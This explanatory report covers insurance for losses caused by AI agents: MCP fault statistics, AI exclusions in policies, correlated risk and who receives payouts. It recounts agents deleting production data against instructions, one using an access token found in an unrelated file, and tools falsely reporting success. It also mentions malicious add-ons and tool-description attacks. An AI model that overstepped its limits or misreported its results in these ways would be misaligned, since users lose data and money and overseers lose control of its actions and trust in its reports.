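| Between the server and its tools | 133 | 32% | A tool's schema doesn't match the inputs it receives |
| Between the host and the server | 120 | 29% | The host starts the server with the wrong settings |
| The server's own setup | 115 | 27% | A software package is missing |
| Documentation | 29 | 7% | The instructions contain a mistake |
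| General programming | 22 | 5% | A typing error crashes the program |

Many of these faults only stop a tool from working, which rarely causes much loss, but others could easily cause losses. Five labels describe tools that logged an operation as successful when it hadn't had the intended effect. Two describe data leaking between sessions, so that one session's actions could affect another. Sixteen involve bad timing between host and server, which can cause timeouts like the one in the repeated-order case.

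Five labels out of 419 is 1.2% of reported faults. Calculating a rate per tool call would require knowing how many calls these projects handled. False reports of success are probably undercounted, because a user who sees one has no reason to file a bug report.

A survey by Taraghi and colleagues suggests that faults in how software handles a tool's response are common. Two-thirds of respondents had encountered them, more than any other type of fault. But only 41 people gave usable answers, although the researchers had collected 10,756 developers' email addresses and advertised on forums. Developers who had run into problems may have been more likely to reply.

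Security figures have similar limits. Kamiński and colleagues cite a study that found at least one defect in 97% of MCP tool descriptions. A defect can be as minor as vague wording, so the figure doesn't mean that 97% of tools are dishonest. Li reports that by February 2026 a review of the marketplace for OpenClaw add-ons had found 341 malicious ones, which had compromised more than 9,000 installations. He doesn't say how many installations there were in total or how much money their owners lost.

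### Three recorded losses

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it ran a database command that deleted live records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent told him he couldn't recover the data, but he restored it with Replit's rollback feature. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised him a refund. The size of the refund is unclear, and Lemkin bore the cost of the lost time, at least initially.

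In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, reported that an agent in the coding tool Cursor had deleted his company's production database. It did so with a single call to the cloud provider Railway, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The call also deleted the backups stored with the database. PocketOS makes software for car rental firms, so the deletion disrupted its customers' work. Railway later recovered the data. It is unknown who paid for the disruption.

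In the third case, OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's inbox in February 2026. She says she had told the agent to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. Li calls the deletion irreversible and mentions no compensation. OpenClaw is free software that runs on the user's own machine, so Yue had no paid provider to ask for a refund.

Nobody can calculate a loss rate from such cases. They became public because they were dramatic or because the victims had large audiences, while a smaller loss, such as $199 on a repeated order, is unlikely to make the news. There is also no count of similar jobs that went well.

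The cases also provide little evidence of how severe financial losses can be. In two of the three, someone restored the data, which can be cheap when a copy survives. Money that a thief has withdrawn is much harder to recover.

### AI exclusions in ordinary policies

Companies that run agents usually have some insurance already. General liability policies cover claims by outsiders, mainly for injury or damaged property. Technology errors and omissions policies cover mistakes in professional or technical services, cyber policies cover events such as hacks, and directors' and officers' policies cover claims against executives.

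Many of these policies don't mention AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) describes the resulting "silent AI" risks as ones that a policy neither explicitly covers nor excludes. The policyholder and the insurer may discover only after a loss that they read the wording differently.

Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may fall under conventional policies. The estimate comes from the report by Trout and colleagues, published by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). AIUC sells insurance for AI agents, so it benefits if companies doubt their existing cover. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and see them as part of a campaign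 to sell new products.

Some insurers are removing the ambiguity by excluding AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms, to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the insurer W. R. Berkley has filed a broader exclusion that applies to directors' and officers' and errors and omissions policies. S&P Global cites a Financial Times report that AIG and Great American have also asked regulators to let them limit their liability for AI.

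*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites a report by the news site The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests. Approval allows an insurer to exclude AI but doesn't require it to, so these figures don't show how many companies have lost cover. CSIS notes that most existing policies are still generally understood to cover AI.

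Cyber insurers have been less eager to exclude AI. An August Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2026) found that most were clarifying their policy wording instead. QBE, for instance, still pays when AI leads to a conventional cyber incident.

The wrong-order case is harder to fit into a cyber policy because there was no attacker or break-in. The agent used access that the user had deliberately given it. According to the same report, some in the industry are discussing an exclusion for costly decisions by agents that act as designed. If the host company's errors and omissions policy excluded AI too, neither policy would cover the $10,000.

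Chubb, a large insurer, tells brokers that losses caused by AI will reach insurers as ordinary claims for cyber breaches, fraud or negligence. It suggests that brokers ask clients, among other questions, which policy would apply if AI outputs caused a customer's loss.

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that insurers were preparing for multimillion-dollar claims over AI agents that escape their companies' control. 金融界's *英媒称保险公司正准备应对因AI代理“失控”而引发的数百万美元索赔* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, attributes the concern to a series of security incidents, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. Insurers and their lawyers were examining whether the insurers would have to pay if such incidents led to lawsuits. Insurance executives also thought that lawsuits against the heads of AI companies could lead to claims under directors' and officers' policies.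 The summary gives no example of a claim that an insurer has paid.

### Cover written for AI

A small market exists for policies that explicitly name AI risks. Armilla, which sells AI liability policies backed by insurers including Chaucer and Axis, raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. AIUC offers up to $50 million and ties its cover to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. Fortune (2025) reports that the standard combines existing frameworks, such as the US government's guidance on AI risk, with safeguards for agents that an auditor can check.

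An audit gives the insurer information about the customer's controls, though not about future losses. A host company that asks for confirmation before every leveraged trade is probably a better risk than one that never asks, even if both use the same model. Snape (2026) reports in *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* that the insurance broker Lockton has warned that transactions without human involvement may need different underwriting and pricing.

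Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions to map what insurers say they cover. They found a public position for 461 of the 1,430 combinations. In 53% of these the insurer claimed to cover the threat, in 28% the position was unclear, and in 20% the wording excluded it. They relied largely on marketing material and warn that the contracts may cover less.

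Attacks through tool descriptions mostly fell into the unclear group. Willison's "lethal trifecta" of conditions for data theft did too, and no product explicitly covered or excluded it.

A $25 million limit would cover 2,500 losses of $10,000. That is enough if errors happen one at a time, but a faulty model update could cause 2,500 wrong orders in a day.

### One fault, many policyholders

Insurance works best when losses are independent. If one policyholder's house burns down, thousands of others keep paying premiums, and the insurer can predict its total claims fairly well. But a fault in a popular model could affect many policyholders at once. Chubb warns that AI can replicate an error across transactions and that losses may become more correlated as companies depend on the same suppliers.

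*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* models this with a shared fault that occurs with probability q. As the insurer adds customers, the variance of its average loss per customer approaches:

```text
q × (1 − q) × (loss with the shared fault − ordinary loss)²
```

Both losses are expected amounts per customer. The formula doesn't include the number of customers, so adding customers can't remove this part of the risk.

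Suppose customers lose an average of $100 each in an ordinary year and $5,000 each in a year with a shared fault, and the chance of a shared fault in any year is 1%. The long-run average loss is $149 per customer per year. By the formula, the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically stray from the average, never falls below about $488 per customer.

The insurer collects $1.49 million a year from 10,000 customers who each pay $149, but a shared fault costs it $50 million. With 100,000 customers, it collects $14.9 million and could owe $500 million. An insurer can normally pass some of its risk to a reinsurer, which insures insurance companies, but the same fault may also affect the reinsurer's other clients.

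None of the products that Leung and colleagues examined covers such losses when they accumulate across many insurers' customers. According to Carrier Management, the industry is also discussing exclusions for events in which one model causes losses at many organisations. Such an exclusion would apply when a host company faced thousands of claims at once and was least able to pay them itself.

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses, modelled partly on the US scheme for nuclear accidents. It also wants a national database of AI incidents, which could supply some of the missing figures on how often losses happen and how large they are. Trout and colleagues suggest that frontier AI developers could insure one another through a mutual insurer that they own. They believe AI insurance policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if the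 industry coordinates.

### Who receives the money?

Most of this insurance protects the company that runs the agent. The table shows what different types of cover could do for the user in the wrong-order case, assuming that no AI exclusion applies:

| Type of cover | Who holds it | When it pays | What the user gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liability insurance | The host company | When the company is legally liable | Whatever the company owes, up to the policy's limit |
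| Cover for the company's own losses | The host company | When the company has costs such as restoring its systems | Nothing |
| Directors' and officers' insurance | The host company, for its executives | When someone makes a covered claim against an executive | Probably nothing |
| An insured performance guarantee | The host company | When the product falls short of the guarantee | Whatever the guarantee promises |
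| Insurance in the user's favour | The user, or the host company on the user's behalf | When the user suffers a covered loss | The loss, up to the policy's limit |

Liability insurance doesn't give the user a better claim. If a valid contract term caps the host company's liability at $120, a $25 million policy doesn't raise the cap. The insurer might not even pay the $120, because policies normally have a deductible, an initial amount that the company must pay itself. The insurer may also pay for lawyers to contest the user's claim. CSIS observes that AI suppliers' liability caps shift the remaining risk to the businesses that use their models, and from there to consumers.

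Liability insurance helps if the user has a good claim against a company that couldn't otherwise pay. But insurers don't normally cover deliberate wrongdoing by their policyholders, so in the false-description case, the operator's policy probably wouldn't cover the $800 that the operator stole.

An insured guarantee could help the user more. Munich Re, a German insurer, has sold one form of this cover since 2018. The AI company guarantees its product's performance to customers, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. A host company could use the same structure to promise a refund whenever its assistant placed an order that contradicted a clear instruction. The user could then claim the $10,000 without proving negligence, though the parties might still dispute whether the instruction was clear.

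The Agentic Risk Standard proposes insurance that would pay the user. All 26 products and exclusions that Leung and colleagues list are for businesses, and none is a policy consumers can buy to cover their own assistants' mistakes.
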